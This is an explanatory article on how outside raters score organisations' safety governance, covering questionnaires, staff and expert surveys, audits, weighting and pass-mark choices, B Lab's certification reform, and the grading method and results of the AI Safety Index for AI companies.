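# Rating organisations' safety governance: surveys, audits and scorecards

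## What does rating an organisation's safety governance mean?

Safety governance is the set of roles, rules, checks and decision rights an organisation uses to keep risk acceptable. In a hospital, it includes the rule that a surgical team counts its instruments before closing the patient, and the nurse's right to halt the operation if the count is wrong. In a chemical plant, it determines who may switch off an alarm and whom they must tell. At a company that builds artificial intelligence (AI), it determines who decides whether to release a model after a worrying test result, and whether anyone can overrule that decision.

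A rating is a published judgement that places organisations on a common scale, such as stars, percentages or letter grades. A scorecard is a table of ratings by topic, often with one overall grade. Hospitals and factories received both long before AI companies did, and much of the evidence on how well ratings work comes from them.

People outside an organisation rate its safety governance because they have to make decisions that depend on it but cannot inspect it directly. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists the likely users of scores for AI companies: regulators checking whether a company meets the law, investors assessing their exposure, firms that build products on another company's model and may inherit its liabilities, and campaigners pressing for stricter rules. An engineer deciding whether to join an AI company also has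 to judge its safety governance from outside. Greater openness would only partly solve the problem, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), because companies have good reasons to keep many safety details confidential and interpreting those details takes expertise. Companies' publications rarely give the exact conditions of a test or show whether anyone softened or withheld a bad result.

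Serious accidents are rare, so an organisation's accident record is a weak guide to its safety. Suppose one plant has a 1-in-200 chance of a major fire each year and a second plant has twice that. The safer plant has a 95% chance of getting through ten years without a fire, and the more dangerous one has a 90% chance. Someone who doesn't know which plant is which, and learns that one of them has gone ten years without a fire, should move from even odds to about 51 to 49 that it is the safer one. AI companies have even shorter records. Stelling and colleagues add that some of the harms from AI could be irreversible or global, which would leave no room for the learning from accidents that improved other dangerous industries. Raters therefore look at how an organisation manages risk, and hope that this helps predict the accidents it will have.

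### Three things called a survey

People who write about safety ratings use the word "survey" for three exercises that have little in common apart from the form.

Raters send a company questionnaire to the organisation they are rating. The Future of Life Institute emailed 35 questions to each of the nine AI companies given letter grades in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and five replied. These questions can uncover facts that outsiders could not find, such as whether the outside testers a company hired also had financial ties to it. But the answers are self-report, meaning information that an organisation supplies about itself. The institute concedes that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also has to decide how to interpret a missing response.

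A staff survey questions the people who work in an organisation, and sometimes others with a stake in it, such as contractors or patients. It usually measures safety climate, which is employees' shared perception of how much safety matters at work. A factory survey might ask workers how strongly they agree that their supervisor would want them to stop the line if a machine guard were missing. Workers know things that policy documents leave out, such as what happens on a night shift when production is behind schedule. They are much less likely to know what the board decided last month or whether a technical safeguard works, and anyone who fears for their job has a reason to rate the organisation favourably.

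In an expert survey, outsiders act as graders. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) proposes sending AI companies' safety policies to independent specialists, preferably more than 20 of them, who would grade each policy from A to F on seven criteria. The organisers would then report the average grade, how widely the graders differed and what reasons they gave. In a Delphi study, graders also see the group's results and one another's anonymised reasons, discuss them in a workshop, and may then change their grades. This takes more time, and Alaga and colleagues warn that participants may move towards the most prominent expert's view instead of the best-argued one.

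Experts bring judgement that is hard to write down as rules, but not inside knowledge. If twenty professors have all read the same policy document, averaging their grades adds no facts about the company beyond those in the document. So a reader of a "survey" that found weak safety governance at a company should first ask who filled in the form, because the result could be an admission by the company, a complaint by its staff or an opinion held by professors.

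### Document review and audits

In a document review, graders score an organisation's documents against fixed criteria. Stelling and colleagues at the non-profit SaferAI scored the safety policies of twelve AI companies against 65 criteria. They published the passage and reasoning behind each score, so a company that disagrees can point to the exact line. Reviewers need no permission and can repeat the review whenever a policy changes.

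A company may not do what it has written, so a rating based on its published documents can be too high. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was. The rating can also be too low, since a company that does careful work but publishes little will score badly. The Future of Life Institute, which also relies mainly on public material, says it has difficulty telling poor transparency from poor practice.

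An audit is an examination by a third party against stated criteria, with access to non-public evidence. Auditors can check whether an organisation's practice matches its rules by reading minutes and logs, interviewing staff, visiting the site and, as Alaga and colleagues suggest for AI companies, carrying out safety tests or watching the company do so. Brundage and colleagues distinguish between verification and evaluation. Verification checks whether a specific claim is true, for instance that a hospital trained 90% of its nurses in infection control last year. Evaluation assesses the qualities of something, in this case whether the training was any good. An auditor who only verifies claims may confirm that a factory followed a rule even though the rule was weak.

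Auditors see more than any other outside rater, but only as much as the audited organisation allows. Brundage and colleagues therefore propose graded assurance levels, so that readers know how much an auditor had to take on trust. At present, they write, AI companies that admit auditors usually do so under one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and the companies can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the result. Another concern is that the audited organisation commonly pays the auditor, and Brundage and colleagues want other payment arrangements explored urgently.

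### The vocabulary of scoring

An indicator is one observable item that a rater scores, such as whether a soap dispenser hangs beside every hospital bed. A rubric is the set of written rules for scoring each indicator. For example, a hospital might get two points for a dispenser at every bed, one for a dispenser in every room, and none for less. The weight of an indicator or topic is its share of the total score. Hand hygiene might make up 40% of a hospital's infection score and instrument sterilisation 60%. A threshold is the minimum score or condition for a pass or a particular grade. A factory might need 70 points out of 100 to pass, but fail regardless of its score if its fire doors are locked.

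Reliability is how far repeated or independent scoring gives the same result, as when two inspectors who visit a ward on the same morning give it the same score. Validity is how far a score measures what its makers say it measures. A count of soap dispensers, for example, is a poor measure of hand hygiene if doctors don't use them. Predictive validity is the narrower idea of how well a score forecasts later outcomes, such as whether high-scoring wards go on to have fewer infections.

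Scores can have one of these qualities without the other. Any two inspectors will agree on the number of dispensers, but that number doesn't show whether people clean their hands. Raters often have to trade the two qualities off, because the items that are easiest to agree on tend to be shallow. Alaga and colleagues chose broad criteria such as "robustness" and "feasibility", and accept that graders may score them inconsistently. Stelling and colleagues objected that such headings don't specify which practices would satisfy them, and divided the subject into much smaller items. That makes their scores easier to check, but it doesn't show that they picked the right items.

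Raters also have to choose between measuring effort and measuring results. A process measure records what an organisation does to be safe, such as the share of machines whose guards a factory inspected this month. An outcome measure records the harm or misbehaviour that follows, such as the number of workers those machines injured. Outcomes matter most, but they arrive late, in small numbers, and are affected by things other than governance. A hospital that accepts the sickest patients, for example, will have more deaths. Process measures are available now and for every organisation, but their connection to safety is an assumption until somebody tests it.

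Most ratings of AI companies rely on process measures. One of the six topics in the AI Safety Index covers outcomes, and it consists partly of benchmarks, which are standard tests of how a model behaves. Benchmarks do not measure harm in the world directly, and the institute that publishes the index says they probably understate it.

### What an AI safety framework is

Much of the rating of AI companies concerns their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy for identifying, measuring and limiting severe risks from its models, especially catastrophic ones such as help with biological or chemical weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of control over the AI itself. Alaga and colleagues find four parts in a typical framework. The company explains how it identifies the ways a model could lead to catastrophe, which tests it runs to see whether a model has the necessary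 abilities, which safeguards it will apply at each level of ability, and how it will make sure its staff follow the policy.

A frontier AI safety policy is mainly a company's promise that if tests show a model has passed a capability threshold (a stated level of dangerous ability), the company will have certain protections in place before it goes further, and will stop if it cannot. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, compared company policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found such thresholds across them, along with conditions for halting release and security for model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model, which a thief could copy). There is no common standard for how much risk is acceptable, so each company sets its own.

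The practice began in September 2023, when Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI followed that December with its Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind in May 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework. The same month, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had promised to publish frameworks before the next summit, held in France in early 2025. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists the signatories, which included firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The full pledge, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), also has a governance clause, in which companies undertook to assign roles, responsibilities and sufficient resources for keeping their promises. Stelling and colleagues counted twelve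 companies with published frameworks in 2025.

Lawmakers then built on the frameworks companies were already writing. California's SB 53 was signed in September 2025 and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). In the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature gave its reason: major developers had voluntarily made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them were reporting in a way that was "consistent and sufficient" to protect the public. The law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must write, publish and follow a framework, and publicly justify any material change to it within 30 days. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for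 each violation of its own framework, though what counts as a violation remains legally unclear.

The European Union's AI Act instead places duties on the providers of the most advanced general-purpose models. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), from the European Commission, offers a voluntary code as one way for providers to show that they comply. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the whole code, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, in the Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), requires signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" framework, justify their criteria for accepting risks, and give the Commission's AI Office an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of confirming it.

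The California law leaves the most work to raters. It lists ten topics that a framework must address, including thresholds, outside assessment and internal governance, but it does not set how strict the company's approach to each must be. A large developer can therefore obey the law with a weak framework, as long as it publishes the framework and follows it. Raters still have to judge whether the framework is good enough.

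### The main kinds of scheme

Raters often combine these methods. For the AI Safety Index, seven outside experts assign grades based on public documents, questionnaire answers and benchmark results. The web edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), gives the averaged grades but not each expert's own grades, which are confidential. The table shows the usual arrangement for each kind of scheme, but individual schemes vary, most of all in who pays.

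| Kind of scheme | Who scores | On what evidence | Who usually pays | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company questionnaire | The rater's staff or a panel | The organisation's own answers | The rater | Scores, sometimes the answers as well |
| Staff survey | The employees, through their answers | What they see and believe at work | The employer or a regulator | Averages, if anything |
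| Expert survey | Outside specialists | Documents and their own knowledge | The body running the survey | Average grades, sometimes with reasons |
| Document review | The rater's analysts | Published policies | The rater or its funders | Scores, at best with quotations and reasons |
| Audit | An independent auditor | Internal records, interviews, tests | The auditee | Often a summary or a redacted report |
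| Mixed scheme, such as the AI Safety Index | A panel of outside experts | Public documents, company answers, benchmarks | The rater | Average grades and selected comments |

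## How do separate judgements become one score or a pass?

To give a chemical plant's risk management a score such as 71 out of 100, or a pass, a rater has to decide which topics to cover, which indicators to look at, what scale to use, how much each item counts, how to combine the results and where to set the pass mark. The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a manual for building country rankings from many separate statistics, compares this work to mathematical modelling and says it owes more to the builder's craft than to accepted scientific rules. Two careful raters can therefore rank the same plants differently without either making a mistake.

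### From an aim to a number

A rater needs a theory of what goes wrong in order to choose topics. A rater who believes that plants catch fire mainly because of worn equipment will look at maintenance, while one who thinks the main cause is workers being afraid to speak up will look at whether anybody can stop the line. Any topic the rater leaves out effectively has a weight of zero.

Each topic then needs indicators. For the right to stop work, a rater might check whether a written rule lets any worker halt production, how often workers did so last year, and whether the plant protects them from punishment afterwards. Overlapping indicators count the same thing twice, but a high correlation doesn't prove that two indicators measure the same thing. In an example from the OECD handbook, the share of firms that use the internet and the share that have a website had a correlation of 0.88 in 2003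 (1 would be a perfect match) but may still measure different things.

A count of stoppages and a yes-or-no answer have different units, so the rater converts both to a common scale, say 0 to 100. The rater can score each plant against a fixed standard or against the other plants. On one relative scale in the handbook, the top 5% receive 100 points, the next band 80, and so on down to 0. On such a scale, some plants always get top marks, even if every plant is dangerous, and if all the plants improve together, their scores don't change.

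The usual way to combine the scores is a weighted average:

S = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ

Here s₁ is the plant's score on the first of n topics and w₁ is that topic's weight. The weights are non-negative and add up to 1. Suppose a plant scores 80 for maintenance (weight 0.5), 60 for training (0.3) and 40 for the right to stop work (0.2). Its total is 40 + 18 + 8 = 66, so it passes with a threshold of 65 but fails with one of 70.

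The handbook describes many ways to set weights and calls all of them essentially value judgements. Equal weights are a judgement too, and may be used only because nobody knew what else to choose. A common alternative is to have each expert divide 100 points among the indicators and then average the results. This works for up to about ten or twelve indicators. With more, the experts start to contradict themselves. They may also give the most points to whatever they think people have neglected, rather than to what matters most.

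The OECD team tested how much the choice of weights matters by applying five weighting methods to an index of technological achievement in 23 countries. Finland came first every time, and countries near the top and bottom moved little. South Korea ranked fifth with equal weights and second when the weights came from comparing indicators in pairs. Norway ranked sixteenth with the pairwise weights but fifth under a method that gives each country the weights that produce its highest score.

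### A rubric for AI safety frameworks

Alaga and colleagues wrote their rubric in 2024, when only four AI companies had published safety frameworks. They began with three broad questions: whether the framework would keep risk acceptable if the company followed it (effectiveness), whether the company will follow it (adherence), and whether outsiders can tell (assurance). They split these into seven criteria, each with two to four indicators, for a total of 21 indicators.

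| Category | Criterion | Number of indicators | One of the indicators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | Credibility | 3 | Does evidence support the claim that the measures would reduce risk? |
| Effectiveness | Robustness | 4 | Does the framework leave adequate safety margins? |
| Adherence | Feasibility | 3 | Does the company have the necessary skills in-house? |
| Adherence | Compliance | 4 | Is it clear who is responsible for carrying out the framework? |
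| Adherence | Empowerment | 2 | Do those people have enough autonomy, for instance from the product team? |
| Assurance | Transparency | 3 | Does the company give reasons for its commitments? |
| Assurance | External scrutiny | 2 | Do third parties audit how the company applies the framework? |

The definition of each grade from A to F covers how fully the framework satisfies the criterion, how much room for improvement remains, and whether the effort matches the stakes. Alaga and colleagues advise against grading all 21 indicators, which would often take too long, and against giving a single overall grade, which would lose too much detail. So the indicators have no points of their own and serve as prompts for the person choosing the grade.

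The same rubric can serve a survey, a Delphi study or an audit. Alaga and colleagues expect a survey to take the least work, but its rigid form leaves little room for context. A Delphi study exposes graders to arguments they had not considered, but it needs a lot of coordination, and many of the invited experts may never reply. Auditors examine the company against the rubric, and they usually must sign non-disclosure agreements to see the evidence. Alaga and colleagues think audits are especially useful for assessing credibility, feasibility, compliance and empowerment, most of which depend on what happens inside the company.

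Alaga and colleagues list six limitations of their own rubric:

- It has no sample commitments, so a company learns what to improve but not how.
- The criteria are hard to measure objectively.
- Few people have the expertise to grade credibly.
- The criteria probably miss something important.
- Neighbouring letters are hard to tell apart, above all in the middle of the scale.
- The criteria have no weights, although they are unlikely to matter equally.

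The missing weights matter because a simple average can hide serious failures. Alaga and colleagues point out that a framework with Fs for credibility and robustness and As for everything else would deserve no praise. If an A is worth 5 points and an F is worth 0, that framework averages 3.6, between a C and a B. They suspect that readers will average the grades in their heads even if nobody publishes an overall score.

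A rater who weights everything equally still has to decide whether that means indicators, criteria or categories. Assurance makes up 24% of the total if each of the 21 indicators counts the same, 29% if each of the seven criteria does, and 33% if each category does. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI had to make the same choice for their much longer list of criteria.

### Yes-or-no items, letter grades and free judgement

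Suppose a rater wants to score how well a company protects whistleblowers. The simplest indicator is whether the company has published a whistleblowing policy. Graders will agree on the answer, but a company whose policy is one paragraph long and sends each complaint to the manager it concerns gets the same score as one with an independent hotline. The OECD handbook describes the same loss of information in scales that record only whether a country is above or below average, where a country 25% above the average gets the same score as one 300% above it.

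A rater can recover some of the content by asking more questions, such as whether the hotline sits outside the normal chain of command and whether it accepts anonymous reports. Each answer is still easy to check. But someone has to think of every question in advance, so a company gets no credit for an excellent but unusual safeguard that the list leaves out. Companies can also use the list to see which boxes they need to tick.

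Letter grades can reflect how good a policy is as well as whether it exists, but graders can disagree about borderline cases. In the rubric by Alaga and colleagues, a C means that there are "notable" areas for improvement and a D means that there are "major" ones, so two sensible graders could give the same policy different grades. Averaging the letters also treats the step from F to E as equal to the step from B to A. A company that goes from no policy to a poor one may reduce risk much more, or much less, than one that polishes a good policy.

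An expert who judges freely can notice things that no checklist covers, such as a strict-looking framework that the chief executive may rewrite overnight. But another expert may have quite different concerns, and a company that receives only a verdict can't tell what would have changed it. Alaga and colleagues try to combine free judgement with defined criteria by asking graders for a letter grade on a defined criterion, along with their reasons and main uncertainties. They say their criteria are vague partly on purpose, because it may be hard to specify precisely what a high-quality framework contains. That is a fair defence for a young field, but it gets weaker as the field learns which practices work. They invite others to write indicators that graders can assess more easily.

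### When strength in one topic offsets weakness in another

In a weighted average, any points lost in one topic can be made up in another. For example, a rater might score two chemical firms, Alder and Birch, using equal weights and a pass mark of 60 for the average. Alder looks after its equipment and trains its staff very well, but workers who stop the line get into trouble. Birch is mediocre at everything. Alder's high scores on equipment and training could make up for its low score on how it treats workers who stop the line.

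| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Maintenance | 95 | 65 |
| Staff training | 85 | 65 |
| Right to stop work | 30 | 65 |
| Average, equal weights | 70 | 65 |
| Result with a pass mark of 60 | Pass | Pass |
| Result if each topic also needs at least 50 | Fail | Pass |
| Average if the right to stop work counts for half | 60 | 65 |

Alder leads on the plain average. If the rater adds a floor, a minimum score in each topic, Alder fails and Birch is the better-rated firm. If the rater instead uses an average with no floor but raises the weight of the right to stop work from a third to a half, and gives the other two topics a quarter each, Birch leads by 65 to 60. The two firms would tie if that weight were about 42%. Nothing has changed at either firm, and a buyer who saw only the final ranking could not tell how close the result was.

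The geometric mean falls between a plain average and a floor. The rater multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. With equal weights, this gives Alder 62 and Birch 65. The OECD handbook compares a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures with one that scores 6 on all of them. Both have a plain average of 6, but their geometric means are 2.14 and 6. The geometric mean also gives a country more reason to improve its low scores. If the uneven country raises one of its 1s to a 2, its geometric mean goes up by 19%, while the even country gains only 4% from raising a 6 to a 7. With a plain average, both would gain a quarter of a point.

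Alaga and colleagues suggest something similar in a footnote, for anyone who insists on an overall grade. They would multiply each category's score by its weight and then multiply the three results together. Multiplying does punish a low score in any category, but the weights in this formula do nothing. They combine into one constant that scales every company's total by the same amount, so they can never change who ranks above whom. For the weights to matter, each has to be an exponent, as in the handbook's version:

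S = s₁^w₁ × s₂^w₂ × … × sₙ^wₙ

Whether a strength in one topic should offset a weakness in another depends on how the topics relate. Sprinklers and fire doors both limit the same fire, so good sprinklers make up for some weakness in the doors. Neither helps with a toxic gas leak. When a strength can't make up for a weakness elsewhere, the handbook advises against both the ordinary average and the geometric mean.

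When a firm must reach a minimum score, or floor, on every topic, one overly harsh grade can fail it. In an average, a grade that is too harsh on one topic may be offset by one that is too kind on another. Suppose a scheme has seven topics, and graders have a 5% chance of wrongly failing a sound firm on each, independently of the others. A sound firm would then have about a 70% chance of passing all seven (0.95 to the seventh power), so the scheme would wrongly reject about three sound firms in ten. Floors therefore need more reliable grading than averages do, or a good appeals process. They also let a single point decide the result, since a firm that scores 49 on a topic with a floor of 50 fails.

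### B Lab drops its 80-point pass mark

B Lab, a non-profit founded in 2006, certifies companies that meet its standards of social and environmental conduct, and calls them B Corps. The standards cover more than safety, but they include how companies treat their workers. For many years B Lab used a points system in which high scores in some areas could freely offset low scores in others. It then replaced that system with minimum requirements.

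Under the points system, which Beauty Independent's *Facing Criticism, B Lab Unveils Stronger B Corp Certification Standards* dates to 2007, a company filled in a long online questionnaire about workers, customers, community, environment and governance, and B Lab reviewed the answers. A company needed 80 points out of 200, more than the 50 to 55 or so that businesses usually get, according to B Lab's Australian branch in *Unpacking the B Impact Score*. There was no minimum in any of the five areas, according to Linklaters' *B Lab updates B Corp certification requirements and makes significant changes*.

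B Lab gave companies points for good practices, such as giving a share of profits to charity, and deducted none for breaking the law. The Los Angeles Times' *Nespresso, Dr. Bronner's and the battle over B Corp certification* (2023) describes Amy's Kitchen, a food company that B Lab certified in 2020. Regulators had fined the company more than $100,000 for worker safety violations going back to 2014, but the violations did not affect its score. The company denied union organisers' allegations against it and said its plants were among the safest in the industry. B Lab told the newspaper that a separate process deals with negative conduct and can block a certification or lead to a public disclosure.

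The pass mark also gave very different companies the same label. Dr. Bronner's, a Californian soap maker, scored 206.7, the highest score ever and more than the supposed maximum. Nespresso, the coffee company owned by Nestlé, was certified with 84.3. More than 30 B Corps and business groups protested against Nespresso's certification in a 2022 open letter, which cited child labour and wage theft and accused B Lab of letting multinationals do the bare minimum. Magali Delmas, who studies corporate environmental practice at the University of California, Los Angeles, told the newspaper that a company could reach 80 points "relatively easily". She also objected that the points were not tied to any particular environmental target.

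B Lab had begun a review in December 2020, before that letter. Its *Share your feedback on the draft of the new standards* (2022) proposed replacing the flexible 80-point rule with "non-negotiable" requirements on ten topics, to make sure that the label still picked out leading companies. B Lab wrote more openly about the faults of the points system in a later consultation paper, *How is performance recognized?*. It said that companies concentrated so much on reaching 80 points that they exaggerated their answers, and that scores from different versions of the questionnaire were hard to compare. It also reported that two-thirds of certified companies had passed only because of points for their business model, which a company could earn if, for example, its product was restoring natural habitats.

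The new standards came out in April 2025 after four years of work and 26,000 pieces of feedback, according to B Lab (2025). They have no cumulative score. A company must meet requirements in seven areas:

- purpose and governance
- climate action
- human rights
- fair work
- environmental stewardship
- diversity and inclusion
- government affairs and collective action

Companies also have to show improvement after three and five years, and larger companies face more and stricter requirements. B Lab said the change would make companies manage their impact as a whole and make the label clearer to the public. Its Australian branch wrote in *Bigger. Bolder. B Corp-ier* that companies would no longer be able to offset poor results in one area with excellent ones in another.

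B Lab's consultation draft still allowed some offsetting. Smaller companies with outstanding business models could have skipped up to 15% of the detailed requirements, and large companies with such models would have had extra time to meet them. The draft also had an "exceeds" grade above "meets", so that companies could still stand out. The published standards contain neither. In its answers to common questions, B Lab says it postponed the treatment of business models because of new European Union rules on consumer claims and a lack of resources for a quick redesign. It says it dropped the "exceeds" grade because meeting the requirements is enough to show good performance. One of the questions comes from a company that had been among the highest scorers and now has no score. Its complaint is reasonable, because a pass doesn't distinguish a company that barely meets the requirements from one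 that far surpasses them.

The new minimums have satisfied some critics but not others. The Grocer, a British trade magazine, welcomed them, agreeing that the old system had let companies do terribly on human rights or climate as long as they did well elsewhere. Dr. Bronner's had already left the scheme. *Dr. Bronner's Statement on Dropping B Corp Certification* asks for a specific minimum, that multinationals get credible outside certification for all their major supply chains, where most of the harm in food and cosmetics occurs. The company's chief executive told the BBC, in *The global environmental award hit by accusations of greenwashing*, that it would rejoin "tomorrow" if B Lab imposed tougher rules on those supply chains. Chris Turner, who runs B Lab's British branch, denied that the reform was a response to big companies joining. The dispute is now about which topics need a minimum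 and how high it should be.

Other companies have found the change too burdensome. Bedaffair, a small Dutch bed maker, gave up its certificate after a recertification that its co-founder Marjolein Vaders described in De Ondernemer's *Dit familiebedrijf maakt al 33 jaar duurzame bedden*. She says B Lab's analysts judged the firm partly by the coming standards while the software still used the old ones, and demanded an environmental management system suited to polluting factories from a workshop with no heavy machinery. This is only her account, but such an error matters more under a scheme of minimum requirements, because under the old rules a firm could have made up for a misjudged item with points from elsewhere.

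The first nine companies met the new standards in June 2026, according to BusinessGreen's *First companies certified under revamped B Corp standards* (2026). They included the cosmetics chain Rituals and the sweet maker Ricola, and Duurzaam Ondernemen's *Eerste bedrijven behalen B Corp-certificering onder nieuwe, strengere wereldwijde standaarden* put the total number of B Corps at more than 10,800. By September, the first British group to qualify included 20 businesses, according to Sillitoe's *New chapter for B Corp* (2026). It is too early to judge from these figures how strict the new standards are, because B Lab is moving its members over in stages and most still hold certificates earned with points.

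## How does the AI Safety Index grade companies?

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. Competition can reward companies for putting profit before safety. The institute hopes to counter this by making companies' safety practices easy to compare, so that a poor grade damages a company's reputation.

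The list of companies has grown by one with each edition. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) covered Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta, xAI and Zhipu AI, a Chinese company now known as Z.ai. The institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) added DeepSeek, and its *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) added Alibaba Cloud. The Summer 2026 edition, published in July, added the French company Mistral. No later edition had appeared by 2 December 2026.

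Scores run from 0 (an F) to 4.3 (an A+).

| Edition | Companies | Indicators | Reviewers | Anthropic's score | OpenAI's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 6 | 42 | 7 | 2.13 | 1.32 |
| July 2025 | 7 | 34 | 6 | 2.64 | 2.10 |
| December 2025 | 8 | 35 | 8 | 2.67 | 2.31 |
| July 2026 | 9 | 37 | 7 | 2.66 | 2.28 |

Both companies seem to have improved quickly between the first two editions, but the institute also cut the indicators from 42 to 34 and changed the size of the panel. The last two editions are easier to compare, because 35 of the 37 indicators in Summer 2026 came from the previous edition.

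### From evidence to a grade

The Future of Life Institute chose companies for 2026 by looking at the model rankings on Arena, a public leaderboard, and at which companies were still investing in the most advanced systems. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition because of its continued research.

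The institute's staff collected evidence until 3 June 2026 and sorted it into six domains:

- **Risk assessment** (6 indicators): how a company tests its models for dangerous abilities, and whether outsiders test them too.
- **Current harms** (9): benchmark results, privacy, watermarking, the company's record on serious incidents, and military use.
- **Safety frameworks** (4): the quality of the company's framework, judged on indicators borrowed from SaferAI.
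- **Existential safety** (4): strategy and research for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- **Governance and accountability** (4): the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- **Information sharing** (10): openness about models and incidents, voluntary commitments, and positions on regulation.

Reviewers receive a grading sheet for each domain, with the facts about each company side by side. For example, the bug bounty section of the Risk Assessment sheet records that Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past a model's safeguards. OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first universal jailbreak to defeat its biology safeguards on all five test questions. xAI pays for ordinary security flaws but excludes its models' behaviour, and the institute found no public programme at DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud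 or Mistral. Each reviewer considers bug bounties alongside the domain's other five indicators and gives each company one letter grade for the whole domain.

A short scale defines the letter grades. In Risk Assessment, a C means partial testing with little external input and serious harms "mostly controlled", while a D means that the company controls those harms poorly. The scale does not weight the indicators within a domain, so one reviewer may treat the lack of outside testing as decisive while another may care more about the company's own tests. The institute wants experts to use this discretion, but admits that it makes grades less consistent. For example, the institute added military use as an indicator in 2026 and gathered evidence on all nine companies, but reviewers explicitly weighed it only for Anthropic.

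The institute averages the reviewers' grades in each domain, though not every reviewer grades every domain. It then takes a plain average of the six domain scores. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so the four indicators on existential safety together count as much as the ten on information sharing. If all 37 indicators counted equally, existential safety would make up 11% of the total and information sharing 27%.

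### The Summer 2026 results

| Company | Score | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
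| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

Existential safety is the weakest domain, with six Fs and no grade above a D+. Reviewers found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy for controlling highly capable systems, but gave them some credit for their research and their support of outside researchers. Information sharing is the only domain in which no company failed.

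In Risk Assessment, Anthropic and OpenAI both dropped from a B to a C+ in half a year. According to the reviewers, no company had run a human uplift trial (a controlled experiment on how much a model helps people cause harm) on the flagship model under review, and almost none had obtained an independent review of its safety tests. In governance, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblowing policy. Reviewers thought Meta's policy was reasonable but marked it down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. They also objected that the four highest-ranked companies had weakened their promises to pause development.

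The overall grade is a plain average of the domain grades, with no minimum in any domain, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing helps to make up for its D+ on existential safety. Only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind would pass if the institute required at least a D in every domain, and no company would pass if it required at least a C.

### What rounding does to the letters

The institute converts reviewers' letter grades to numbers on the American grade-point scale. An A is worth 4.0, a B 3.0, a C 2.0, a D 1.0 and an F 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute then averages the numbers and converts the averages back to letters. Every overall grade it published is consistent with rounding down, which gives a company the highest letter whose value its score has reached. Rounding to the nearest value would be just as reasonable, and would change six of the nine grades.

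| Company | December 2025 score | July 2026 score | Published grade | Nearest grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | **B-** |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | **C+** |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | **D** |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | **D** |
| xAI | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | **D-** |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | **D-** |
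| Mistral | not graded | 0.33 | F | F |

The rounding method affects the headlines. The institute stressed that no company had scored above a C+, but Anthropic was 0.04 short of a B-. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that one company each from the United States, China and Europe had failed. If scores had been rounded to the nearest grade, only Mistral would have failed.

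Rounding down can also let one reviewer override the rest. If six reviewers give a company a B- and a seventh gives it a C+, the average is 2.64, which rounds down to a C+.

OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C because its score slipped from 2.31 to 2.28, and a C+ requires 2.3. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07, but it kept its C. The institute's scorecard has a downward arrow next to OpenAI's grade and none next to Google DeepMind's. If six people graded OpenAI in a given domain, changing one person's grade from a C to a B would have raised its overall score by about 0.03, enough to keep the C+.

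Such a small drop may have nothing to do with OpenAI's conduct. Between December 2025 and July 2026, two of the eight reviewers listed by the Future of Life Institute left the panel and one new reviewer joined. The institute also added the indicators on incidents and military use. Its Summer 2026 report gives OpenAI both grades, a C on the scorecard and a C+ in the paragraph introducing the results.

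### Leaving out one domain

A ranking is fragile if it depends on a single domain. The scorecard gives domain results only as letters, but readers can still roughly estimate each company's score without one of the domains. The six domain scores add up to six times the overall score. If the institute rounds domain scores down to letters as well, a C+ means a domain score of at least 2.3 and less than 2.7. That would explain why Meta's six letters average only 1.05 when its overall score is 1.32.

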